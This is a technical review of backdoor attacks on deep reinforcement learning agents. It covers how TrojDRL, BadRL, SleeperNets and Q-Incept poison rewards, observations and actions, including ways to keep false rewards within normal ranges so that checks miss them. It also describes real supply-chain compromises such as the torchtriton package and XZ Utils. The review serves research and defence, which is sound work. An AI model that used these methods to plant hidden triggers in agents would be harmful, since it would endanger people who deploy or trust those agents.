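# Component-specific backdoors in deep reinforcement learning: what has been studied and what has not

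## How a reinforcement learning agent is built, and where a backdoor can enter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score and adjusts. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) does this with neural networks. A backdoor in an agent is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen signal, the trigger. Most people who train agents assemble them largely from software that others wrote. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, posted July 2025) said that general weaknesses in the software supply chain had been documented but that "DRL component-specific backdoors remain unexplored". Whether this was right depends on what the parts of an agent are, who supplies them, and which of them count as components.

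### The decision problem

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in and A the set of actions open to the agent. P gives the transitions: for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. R gives the reward, a number, for each step. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. The agent's policy π, here a neural network, maps what the agent observes to an action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

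J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

The agent rarely sees the whole state. It sees an observation, such as a screen image or a depth-camera picture. Papers on backdoors often call both the "state", which can be confusing because an attacker who adds a white square to the image changes the observation but not the state of the game.

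A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Tampering at one step therefore also affects which states the agent visits later. Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), identifies this feedback loop as one of the main differences between the two settings. The reward takes the place of the label and is the learning algorithm's only information about what the user wants, so a person who can change the reward in certain states can change what the agent learns to do there.

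### One training step through the software

In the Atari game Breakout, for example, an agent learns to keep a ball in play with a paddle and scores points by breaking bricks. An emulator runs the game, and the environment is code that wraps the emulator in a standard interface. The usual interface is that of Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) present in *Gymnasium* as the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. The interface's two main functions are `reset`, which draws a starting state and returns the first observation, and `step`, which takes an action, computes the next state, and returns the new observation and the reward.

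Wrappers are thin layers of code that usually sit between the environment and the agent and change what passes between them. A wrapper may shrink the image, turn it grey, or stack the last four frames so that the agent can see which way the ball is moving. Wrappers can also alter what the agent learns, even without an attacker, as an example from Towers and colleagues shows. By default, Gymnasium applies a wrapper that ends an episode after a set number of steps. If the learning code treats this cut-off as the true end of the task, it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, but if it treats the cut-off as an interruption, it fills in an estimate of the rewards still to come. In a racing task, the first approach gives the agent no reason to avoid a crash just past the finishing line, while the second teaches it to drive as though the race went on.

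The policy network receives an observation and picks an action, the environment returns the result, and the training code stores all of this in a buffer. On-policy algorithms, the best known of which is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), learn only from what the current policy has just done, so they keep a short rollout buffer and empty it after each update. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN (the deep Q-network), sample from a much larger replay buffer of past experience. Vyas and colleagues used one set of PPO agents that trained on eight parallel copies of the game for 128 steps each, so each update used 1,024 stored steps, and ten million steps of play gave nearly ten thousand updates.

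The code uses the buffer to calculate an advantage for each step. PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return from each position. The advantage is the return that followed the action minus the return the critic predicted. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0, the agent moves left, and the rewards that follow total 2.6. The advantage is +0.6, and the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights, makes "left" slightly more likely in similar positions. Now suppose the image contains a white square, the critic again predicts 2.0, the agent moves right, and the rewards total 1.5. The advantage is −0.5, so "right" should become less likely. An attacker who adds 1 to the stored reward changes the advantage to +0.5 without altering the calculation itself. After enough repetitions, the network learns to move right whenever the image contains a white square.

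At intervals the code saves the weights to a file, the checkpoint, which the user may deploy, publish or hand to somebody else.

| Part | What passes through it | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or game emulator | Actions in, next states out | An outside project, such as MuJoCo or PyBullet for robotics |
| Environment and reward function | Observations, rewards, the end of an episode | Benchmark maintainers for standard tasks, the user for new ones |
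| Wrappers | Observations, actions and rewards in transit | Gymnasium, the training library or the user |
| Policy network | Observations in, actions out | The training library or a published reference implementation |
| Buffer and advantage estimate | Stored observations, actions and rewards | A training library, such as Stable Baselines3, CleanRL or RLlib |
| Optimiser | Gradients and weights | A general deep learning library, such as PyTorch |
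| Checkpoint | Weights | The user, or a stranger who shared it on a site such as Hugging Face |
| Training script and settings | The choice of all the other parts | The user, often from a template |

The user may write only a small part of the system, but when the task is new, that part normally includes the reward function. *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots* (2024) describes a robotics project whose developers wrote their own Gymnasium environment and two reward functions, one that rewards the agent at every step and one that rewards it only at the end. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return states, while other code computes the reward. A malicious author of such a simulator can therefore neither read nor change the reward.

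Vyas and colleagues say that users seldom check the parts they did not write, and that they treat buffers as black boxes because small changes to the code can spoil training. This is plausible, but they offer no survey of practitioners, and the work they cite for it at that point, by Gu and Dao in 2023, introduces a neural network architecture. A cautious reader might not rely on the assumption, which matters because much of a buffer's appeal to an attacker is its low visibility.

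### What counts as a backdoor, and how researchers measure one

In the simplest case the trigger is a pattern pasted over part of the observation. Vyas and colleagues write the triggered state s̃ as

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

Here s is the original observation, Δ holds the trigger's values, m is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as s, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The trigger's values replace the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leave the rest unchanged. For a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of an 84-by-84 greyscale image, the mask has nine ones among its 7,056 entries, and Δ is 255 (white) at those nine. The target action is whatever the attacker wants the agent to do when it receives the modified observation, such as keep moving the paddle to the right.

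A trigger can be a series of moves instead of a patch. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent in a two-player game makes these moves, so the attacker can activate the backdoor without tampering with the victim's observations.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples and poisoning. An adversarial example is an input adjusted to fool a network at run time. It exploits mistakes left by ordinary training, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, use "poisoning" to mean tampering with training so that the agent performs worse overall. This damage often shows at once, whereas a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears. But "poisoning" is also the usual name for the method used to plant most backdoors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes backdoor attacks as a training-time poisoning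 threat, and the "poisoning rate" of a backdoor attack is the share of training steps that the attacker alters. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data, by editing the weights of a finished model.

Vyas, in the thesis, sets out what a successful backdoor has to achieve. Write R(π, E) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment E, and Ẽ for the same environment with the trigger in it. Let π* be a normally trained policy and π_b the backdoored one. Then, for some small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂:

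- |R(π*, E) − R(π_b, E)| < ε₁: without the trigger, the two agents score about the same.
- R(π*, E) − R(π_b, Ẽ) is as large as possible: with the trigger, the backdoored agent does badly.
- |R(π*, E) − R(π*, Ẽ)| < ε₂: the trigger makes little difference to a normal agent.

The last condition is an important control. Without it, a black rectangle that hid the ball would be mistaken for a backdoor, because it would ruin any agent's score.

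Experimenters turn these aims into three measurements. Clean performance is the backdoored agent's score without the trigger, as a share of the score of an agent trained without an attack. If the normal agent averages 400 points and the backdoored agent averages 380, clean performance is 380/400, or 95%. The drop in return is the share of the backdoored agent's score lost when the trigger is present. If its average falls from 380 to 95, the drop is (380 − 95)/380, or 75%. The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. If it does so in 270 of 300 triggered steps, the rate is 90%.

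The last two figures, the drop in return and the attack's success rate, can differ widely. Vyas and colleagues measured TrojDRL, an attack from 2020, on Breakout. The trigger cut the return by 53%, but the agent took the target action only 26.9% of the time. Breakout usually has four actions, so an agent choosing at random would take each one 25% of the time. In that experiment the trigger disrupted the agent's play, but there is little evidence that it made the agent choose the target action. A success rate is informative only when compared with how often an unattacked agent takes the same action.

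Papers also differ in what they measure under the same name. For games, Rathbun and colleagues average the probability that the policy gives to the target action. For robots, whose actions are continuous commands, they count a success when every part of the command falls within 0.2 of the target. They also report clean performance in raw points, not as a percentage. Ranking attacks by figures from different papers therefore requires some care.

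### Where the attacker gets in, what changes, and where the backdoor ends up

Discussions of these attacks often conflate the entry point, the quantity the attacker alters, and where the backdoor ends up. It helps to separate the three because the claim that component backdoors "remain unexplored" is only about entry points.

Vyas and colleagues define the point of infection as the earliest compromised stage in the supply chain. If a malicious library corrupts a training run, the point of infection is when the library was added to the project, rather than when the run took place. The attack may alter the observation, the action, the reward, the transition to the next state, or the weights. In most published attacks on agents, the backdoor ends up in the weights of the policy network, so inspecting the finished agent will usually reveal little about how the backdoor got there.

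Two attacks can alter the same stored data but enter the system in different ways. Rathbun and colleagues describe a family of earlier attacks as "outer loop": the attacker lets the agent play, then edits the stored steps before the algorithm learns from them. This often requires malware with access to the training machine's memory. In the rollout buffer attack of Vyas and colleagues, the buffer code that the user installs alters the data, so the attacker can publish a package and wait for people to install it instead of breaking into a particular machine. Both kinds of attack tamper with the data used for the next update, and both leave the backdoor in the weights. Classifying them by what they alter would therefore group them together and make the buffer attack seem already studied, even though its entry point is very different.

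Existing classifications mostly serve purposes other than showing where a backdoor enters. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides attacks into those that add a pattern to the observation and those that work through an opponent's behaviour. This division suits a defence that watches a running agent, but it omits the supply chain. Liu and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker can read or write the victim's observations, rewards and policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists the rollout buffer attack under "post-training" attacks, next to one that edits finished weights, although a malicious buffer acts during training, over repeated updates. This looks like a mistake, and it is an easy one to make when a classification has no separate category for the entry point.

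### Two senses of "component-specific"

In the narrow sense, a component is code in the training stack, such as a buffer, a wrapper or a preprocessing routine. A backdoor enters through this code, and the user's own script is unchanged. Vyas and colleagues had a similar sense in mind. They describe a model by its architecture and weights, and add a term for the auxiliary structures used in training, such as reinforcement learning libraries, environment wrappers and preprocessing pipelines. They observe that corrupting one of these structures corrupts the weights but leaves the architecture unchanged.

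The broad sense covers any part that someone else supplies, including simulators and the ready-made agents that a new agent practises against. In this sense, the claim was already doubtful when it appeared, because Liu and colleagues had posted their attack two months earlier, in May 2025. Their attack reaches the victim through a downloaded opponent that makes only legal moves, and they call it the first documented realistic attack on the reinforcement learning supply chain. Rathbun and colleagues later called malicious simulators a "previously unexplored threat". These claims to be first can all be true only if each is about a different part.

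Rathbun and colleagues present their simulator attack as a wrapper around an honest simulator. The narrow sense covers this kind of malicious code, but only the broad sense covers the attacker, who is a simulator developer. According to Vyas's thesis, TrojDRL already allowed in 2020 for a "weak" attacker who cannot touch the user's training process and can only tamper with the environment by changing the observations and rewards it returns. If describing such an attacker counts as exploring a component, researchers had been exploring supplied components for five years by July 2025. Far fewer studies qualify if exploring means putting the backdoor into a part that a user would really install and measuring the effect.

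## Backdoors made by altering observations, actions and rewards during training

The best-known attacks on agents plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some observations and changing the corresponding rewards. A recurring problem in this research between 2019 and 2024 was that small false rewards often failed to change what the agent preferred, while large ones were easy to notice.

### TrojDRL and fixed rewards

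In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari games. They called this the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, but *BACKDOORL* notes that Yang and colleagues backdoored a maze-walking agent in the same year. TrojDRL's trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the latest frame. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch and replaced the reward for that step with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other.

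The penalty matters as well as the bonus. If every triggered step earned +1, the critic would soon predict a high return whenever the patch appeared, and the target action's advantage would shrink towards zero. Penalising the other actions keeps the critic's prediction low, so the target action's advantage stays positive.

In the "strong" version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest. In the "weak" version, the attacker leaves the agent's actions unchanged and sets the reward according to them. Kiourti and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which forces a random action on each triggered step and always rewards it, so that the agent learns to act randomly when it sees the patch.

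Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, could be enough for the targeted attacks. The backdoored agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, with the patch on screen, they lost a life after an average of 24 steps (strong attack) or 26 steps (weak attack). Without the patch, they lasted 660 and 621 steps. A normal agent lasted 723 steps with the patch and 613 without it, so the patch alone did not ruin a normal agent's play.

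The small difference between the strong and weak attacks matters for the question of components because a weak attacker needs no more access than an environment's developer has. But Kiourti and colleagues made these changes inside their own training loop rather than building a malicious environment for a user to install.

### Why a fixed reward can be too small

Suppose the trigger appears in a position where the best ordinary action leads to future rewards worth 10, the target action leads to future rewards worth 4, and neither earns an immediate reward. The attacker sets the immediate reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for the other. The ordinary action is now worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the target action 4 + 1 = 5, so the attack fails because the agent still does better by ignoring the trigger.

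Larger rewards of +4 and −4 would work here, making the ordinary action worth 6 and the target action 8. However, the size needed depends on the original gap in value between the two actions, which varies between tasks and between positions in the same task. In Breakout the gap is usually small, because a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. This may be why ±1 was enough there. In Highway Merge, a simplified driving task where a wrong move can cause a crash, fixed-reward attacks needed rewards of ±30 to ±40 to have any success.

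Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) reported those experiments in *SleeperNets* and also proved that fixed rewards can't work in every task. Their proof uses two small decision problems. In one, an action other than the target leads to a long series of later rewards. For any fixed bonus the attacker chooses, some version of this problem has later rewards that outweigh it, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1.

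The other problem is that the attack can harm clean performance. In one example, an agent can reach its goal by a fast route or a worse, slower one. Under attack, each triggered step adds a bonus to the reward, so the slow route can yield a higher return because it has more steps. The agent then learns to take it even when there is no trigger. In this example, the slow route has the higher return only if the discount factor is greater than 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the discount factor must be above 0.995, higher than the common setting of 0.99. The example therefore proves that the damage is possible without showing that it's likely at ordinary settings.

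Stronger evidence of a trade-off comes from the Car Racing game, where the same researchers tried the weak version of TrojDRL with two reward sizes. With rewards of ±5, the agent kept 96.2% of a normal agent's score, but the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With ±10, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time, but the agent kept just 26.6% of the normal score. A user would probably reject an agent that drove so badly, so neither setting gave the attacker a usable backdoor.

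### BadRL and the choice of steps

TrojDRL spreads its poisoned steps evenly through training, so many of them fall at moments when the agent's action hardly matters. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), tried to poison only the moments that count. They give each state an attack value:

V_A(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†)

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, π*(s) is the best action, and a† is the target action. In the example above, the attack value is 10 − 4 = 6. The attacker records the attack values seen so far and poisons a step only if its value is among the highest. When the agent is in use, the attacker again uses the trigger only in states with high attack values.

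BadRL also adjusts the trigger. The attacker searches for a pattern that makes the weight updates from triggered observations resemble those from clean observations. The aim is for ordinary training to reinforce the backdoor, which it might otherwise overwrite.

With this method, Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout, and 0.002% in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The attack success rate was 100% in all four games. TrojDRL reached 99.4% in Pong but only 26.8% in Breakout, 35.3% in Q*bert and 15.9% in Space Invaders.

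A lower poisoning rate probably explains why TrojDRL reached only 26.8% in Breakout, compared with 99% to 100% originally. Cui and colleagues list a single rate for each game, which suggests that TrojDRL had about a tenth of its original budget. In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version of TrojDRL on Breakout with 0.03% poisoning, and it succeeded 99.8% of the time. TrojDRL's results on Breakout therefore vary widely, and the 26.9% that Vyas and colleagues measured there should not be treated as a fixed property of the attack.

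BadRL needs greater access to achieve its low poisoning rate. The attacker needs a simulator of the victim's task to estimate Q*, and this may be hard to get if the task is proprietary. Cui and colleagues call the attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses. But adjusting the trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network, as Rathbun and colleagues point out, and this is a lot of access for a black-box attack.

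The adjusted trigger may also account for much of BadRL's success. Rathbun and colleagues tested a version with a hand-made trigger, and its success rate was 47.2% in Q*bert and 0.2% in Highway Merge. This may be because BadRL selects the states where the target action is most harmful, which, by the earlier arithmetic, are also the states where a fixed reward has the largest gap to overcome.

### SleeperNets and rewards adjusted afterwards

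SleeperNets makes the size of the gap irrelevant. For each triggered step, the attacker replaces the reward with:

- 1 − γV(s′) if the agent took the target action
- 0 − γV(s′) if it took any other action

V(s′) is the expected return from the next state, s′. When the learning algorithm calculates the total value of the step, it adds γV(s′) to the reward. This cancels the −γV(s′) already in the reward, leaving only the 1 or the 0.

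In the example, the discounted future value is 10 after the ordinary action and 4 after the target action. The attacker records a reward of 0 − 10 = −10 for the ordinary action and 1 − 4 = −3 for the target action. The totals are then −10 + 10 = 0 and −3 + 4 = 1, so the target action's total is higher by 1. The difference would still be 1 if the future values were 1,000 and −50.

The position was worth 10 to a good player, but with the trigger it is worth at most 1. The agent would therefore learn to avoid the moves that led there, and its clean performance would suffer. To prevent this side effect, the attacker raises the reward on the preceding step by the difference, here 9 before discounting.

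The attacker has to estimate V(s′), which is why SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack. Once the episode is over, the attacker can add up the discounted rewards that followed each step. A TrojDRL attacker has to set the reward during play, before knowing which rewards will follow. SleeperNets poisons randomly chosen steps, although *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes it as selecting critical states.

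Rathbun and colleagues prove that in the altered decision problem, an optimal policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present and plays optimally otherwise. The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the exact value of every state. It also applies only to optimal policies, which a neural network may not reach in finite training. The proof gives good reason to expect the attack to work, but the experiments are still needed to show that it does.

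Those experiments covered six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in every task, averaged over three training runs, and its agents kept at least 96.5% of a normal agent's score. The weak version of TrojDRL had success rates from 57.2% in Highway Merge to 99.8% in Breakout. The researchers removed TrojDRL's ability to change actions and BadRL's adjusted trigger to compare the reward methods on equal terms. This is reasonable, but it somewhat favours SleeperNets because the rival attacks were not at full strength.

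To test the explanation more directly, the researchers multiplied the future-value term by a factor α, where α = 0 removes the term and α = 1 keeps it whole. In Car Racing, with the larger of two reward settings, the success rate was 22.3% at α = 0, 73.7% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. In Breakout, it was 100% throughout. This fits the theory well, since a wrong turn can spin a racing car off the track, while a wrong move in Breakout often has no consequence.

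Some of the set-ups are less realistic than others. The researchers reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout by poisoning only while the success rate was below 100%, which requires the attacker to keep testing the agent during training. In the bitcoin task, the trigger was an extra yes-or-no input added to the observation. The researchers therefore didn't need to use a false price, which might make the target action sensible, but a user would be more likely to notice a new input than a few changed pixels.

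### Q-Incept and the limits on rewards

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced false rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 in Q*bert, where the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple check for values outside this range would detect them. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the attacker's changes.

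Kiourti and colleagues said that their rewards stayed within the normal range, which they assumed was −1 to 1. The later paper instead uses the range that each game actually produces. In a game that never gives negative rewards, a reward of −1 is within the first range but outside the second. The second range seems better for judging whether a user could detect the attack.

The paper then shows by counterexample that changing rewards within their original range can't guarantee a successful attack. From a starting state, one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), and the target action ends the episode with no reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the most the attacker can do is give 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. At γ = 0.99, the target action then has a return of 1 and the other action 99. The target action has the lower return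 whenever γ is above one half.

Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, doesn't help, because the action still leads to the same poor outcome however much experience the agent gets of it. The result means that an attacker who can change only observations and rewards, and must keep the rewards within their normal range, can't count on success in an unfamiliar task. It doesn't rule out success in particular tasks, and TrojDRL still worked in Breakout when the researchers enforced the limits.

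Q-Incept gets around this by changing the stored actions. The attacker finds a step where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the stored action with the target action. The learning algorithm then credits the target action with an outcome that another action produced. In the running example, with rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the attacker relabels a step where the agent took the ordinary action. The target action now appears to lead to a future with a value of 10, and a reward of 1 brings its total to 11, compared with at most 10 for the ordinary action.

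The attacker also edits steps where the agent took some other action and the outcome was bad, adding the trigger and giving the lowest permitted reward but leaving the action unchanged. To tell good steps from bad, the attacker trains a separate deep Q-network on the victim's experience. Because the attacker makes these edits after the episode ends, the agent never performs the false actions.

The researchers compared the three attacks on seven tasks, limiting the false rewards to the range of real rewards seen so far. These are the attack success rates at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried for each task:

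| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

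The Highway Merge results show how much SleeperNets depends on large rewards. Without limits on rewards, it succeeded 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With them, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attacks all get similar results in Breakout, so a paper that reports success only in that game shows fairly little.

Relabelling actions appears to be the decisive part of Q-Incept. When Rathbun and colleagues left this step out, the attack's success rate in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. The full attack is not reliable in every environment. In Pacman, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, its average success rate was 60.1%, with a standard deviation of 46.1 points over five training runs. At the higher rate, its agents also had the lowest clean score of the three attacks in Pacman, 583 against 666 for SleeperNets and 671 for TrojDRL, but the scores varied so much that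 this could be due to chance.

### Opponents, teams and recorded data

In *BACKDOORL* (2021), where an opponent's moves trigger the backdoor, the attacker is a developer who trains the whole agent and hands it over. This attacker does not need to deceive the learning algorithm with false rewards.

The developer first trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step. The developer then records games in which a good player competes normally and games in which the losing agent takes over after the opponent gives the trigger. A single network learns to imitate both. The network includes an LSTM, a form of memory that lets it keep losing after the trigger has ended. The agent must lose quickly because this memory fades. In a race between two humanoid figures, the agent trained to lose failed after about 54 steps, while an agent that did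 nothing took about 110.

The trigger was standing still for a short time. In four two-player games, it lowered the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The paper reports that the victim's losing rate rose by 4% to 33%, but its own results for the humanoid race show a fall from 52.2% to 20.8%, while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. The backdoor mostly stopped the victim from winning, which is a weaker effect than making it lose.

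*BACKDOORL* also reports no test of a normal agent against an opponent that performs the trigger. This control would have been useful because Gleave and colleagues, whose earlier work *BACKDOORL* builds on, had trained opponents to beat agents that had no backdoor.

In cooperative tasks, an attacker can target a state instead of an action. *One4All*, a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, attacks a team by manipulating one of its members. Rathbun and colleagues describe the attack's aim as making an agent move towards a particular state. Such an attack would be hard to judge by the usual success rate, because the agent may reach the same state through many series of actions.

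*BAFFLE* (2022) extended backdoor attacks to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting during training. The paper notes that attacks on online training often assume the attacker can break into the environment or manipulate the training process. An attacker who supplies a poisoned dataset needs to do neither. According to Cui and colleagues, *BAFFLE* considers changing rewards on consecutive steps or on steps scattered through the data. They object that a long run of changes could distort the policy and make the attack easier to notice.

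By 2021 or 2022, researchers had therefore put backdoors into supplied components in the broad sense, which includes finished agents and shared datasets. Neither paper covers components in the narrow sense.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

*TooBadRL* (2025) focuses more on the trigger than earlier work did, optimising when to insert it, which entries of the observation to change and what values to give them. With PPO, it reports success rates of 99.9% in Acrobot, 98.0% in BipedalWalker, 97.1% in Pendulum and 98.3% in Hopper, with normal performance close to that of clean agents. Several of these tasks require continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, whereas Atari agents choose from a short list of moves. Kiourti and colleagues expected backdoors to work on agents with continuous actions but did not test this.

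*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies attacks that can change only part of what an agent observes. In a simulated game, the experimenter can overwrite any part of the observation. A real robot may combine a camera image with other readings, such as its own speed, and an attacker who holds up a printed pattern changes only the image. The paper's attack, DGBA, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to learn a range of printable triggers that work under this restriction. The paper reports that DGBA consistently outperformed earlier attacks in tests on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Research on offline data also continued in 2026 with an attack called CS-GBA.

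These papers make triggers more effective or practical, but this does little to help an attacker get the poisoned data into the victim's training run.

### Buffers and the access that attackers need

Sun, Huo and Huang mentioned hacking the observation buffer in a 2020 paper on poisoning in general, before component backdoors were claimed to be unexplored. According to Cui and colleagues, the 2020 method times its attacks by measuring how far the poisoned data would move the policy. SleeperNets went further and planted backdoors by altering stored trajectories. With an algorithm such as DQN, the altered trajectory goes into the replay buffer, while PPO uses it directly for the next update.

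Neither paper studied how a tampered buffer would reach the victim. For both SleeperNets and Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker is already inside the training computer, and in the Q-Incept paper they add that the attacker can't change the simulator's source code. Both papers recommend isolating the training system. Isolation helps against an intruder, but it offers less protection if the malicious code arrives in a package the user chose to install. TrojanentRL, the rollout buffer attack of Vyas and colleagues, starts from that possibility. Two other attacks also use supplied components. SCAB works through an opponent, and Daze works through a simulator.

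The table lists what each of the main attacks assumes during training. Each attack also requires someone who can present the trigger once the agent is in use.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What else the attacker needs | Where the attacker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Observations, actions and rewards during play | Nothing more | At a company that trains the agent for the user |
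| TrojDRL, weak | Observations and rewards during play | Nothing more | Behind the environment that the user trains in |
| BadRL | Observations and rewards during play, and in the stronger version actions | A simulator of the task, and gradients from the victim's network to adjust the trigger | Between the agent and its environment |
| SleeperNets | Stored observations and rewards after each episode | Nothing more, though testing the agent during training allows a lower poisoning rate | Inside the training computer |
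| Q-Incept | Stored observations, actions and rewards after each episode | A second network to estimate which actions were good | Inside the training computer |
| BACKDOORL | The whole training process | A way to play against the finished agent | At the developer who supplies the agent |
| BAFFLE | Entries in a recorded dataset | A user who trains on that dataset | At a supplier of data |

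## Documented supply-chain weaknesses in the software that agents are built with

A malicious buffer or wrapper is dangerous only if an attacker can get it onto the computers of people who train agents. To show that this is realistic, Vyas and colleagues cite three "real-world cases": a fake PyTorch package, a way to take over old account names on Hugging Face, and a backdoor in the XZ Utils compression software. The PyTorch and XZ Utils cases were real attacks, but the Hugging Face case was a demonstration by a security company, which reported no attack by anyone else.

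### A false PyTorch package

Much reinforcement learning software is built on PyTorch, a deep learning library. Its developers publish a stable version and a "nightly" version with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python's installer, pip, gets most packages. When pip found the name in both places, it chose the copy on PyPI. People who used pip to install the nightly version between 25 and 30 December received the false package without making any mistake. The stable version was unaffected.

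According to PyTorch, the false package contained a program that collected the computer's name, the username, and environment variables, which often hold passwords for online services. It also copied keys that give access to other computers and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent everything to an outside server. The program ran only when the user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen.

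The program skipped any file larger than about 100,000 bytes. At four bytes per weight, that is about 25,000 weights, and an agent that plays Atari games from images usually has many more. The attacker evidently wanted credentials, not trained models. PyTorch's description does not suggest that the program changed any calculation or weight.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, but its report does not name whoever noticed it. The developers then renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to stop anyone from doing the same again. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) adds that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders have no obvious way to check this.

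A component-level backdoor could arrive in the same way, inside a supplied package.

### Reused account names on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing trained models and datasets. Code that downloads a model identifies it by its account name and model name. When an account changes its name, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* showed that this redirect stopped working once somebody else registered the old name. Code that still used the old name would then download whatever the new owner had put there.

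Legit Security, which sells software that detects such problems, called the technique "AIJacking". Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* reported the findings in October 2023. The researchers looked for vulnerable names by taking lists of old models from an internet archive and checking which addresses now redirected elsewhere. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more.

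The researchers also took over a real name, "sberbank-ai", whose owner had changed it to "ai-forever". The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face already had a system for retiring popular names, but it had not retired this one, and staff blocked the name by hand after the researchers reported it. The download total doesn't show how many people still used the old name in their code, so it gives little idea of how many were at risk. The "tens of thousands" in the title is an estimate of potential victims.

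This was a demonstration, so there was no harmful payload to analyse. The case may be the most relevant of the three to backdoors in agents, because an attacker who controls an account name can choose the weights that users download. Those weights could contain a backdoored agent even if the file has no malicious code. The agent would be a supplied checkpoint, which is a component only in the broad sense.

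Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a related weakness in *Model Namespace Reuse*: anyone could register the name of a deleted account again. This allowed attackers to run code on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects, according to the report. In the earlier case, Hugging Face advised requesting a specific revision of a model, so that the download fails if the account has changed hands.

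### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained malicious code.

Someone with permission to change the project's source code added most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The piece that activated it was only in the project's released packages, not in its public source code, so even a careful review of the source would have missed it. Freund thought it unlikely that an outsider had broken into this person's computer, because the same person had discussed "fixes" for the errors it caused on public mailing lists. Users received the affected versions through Linux distributions, mostly in pre-release editions.

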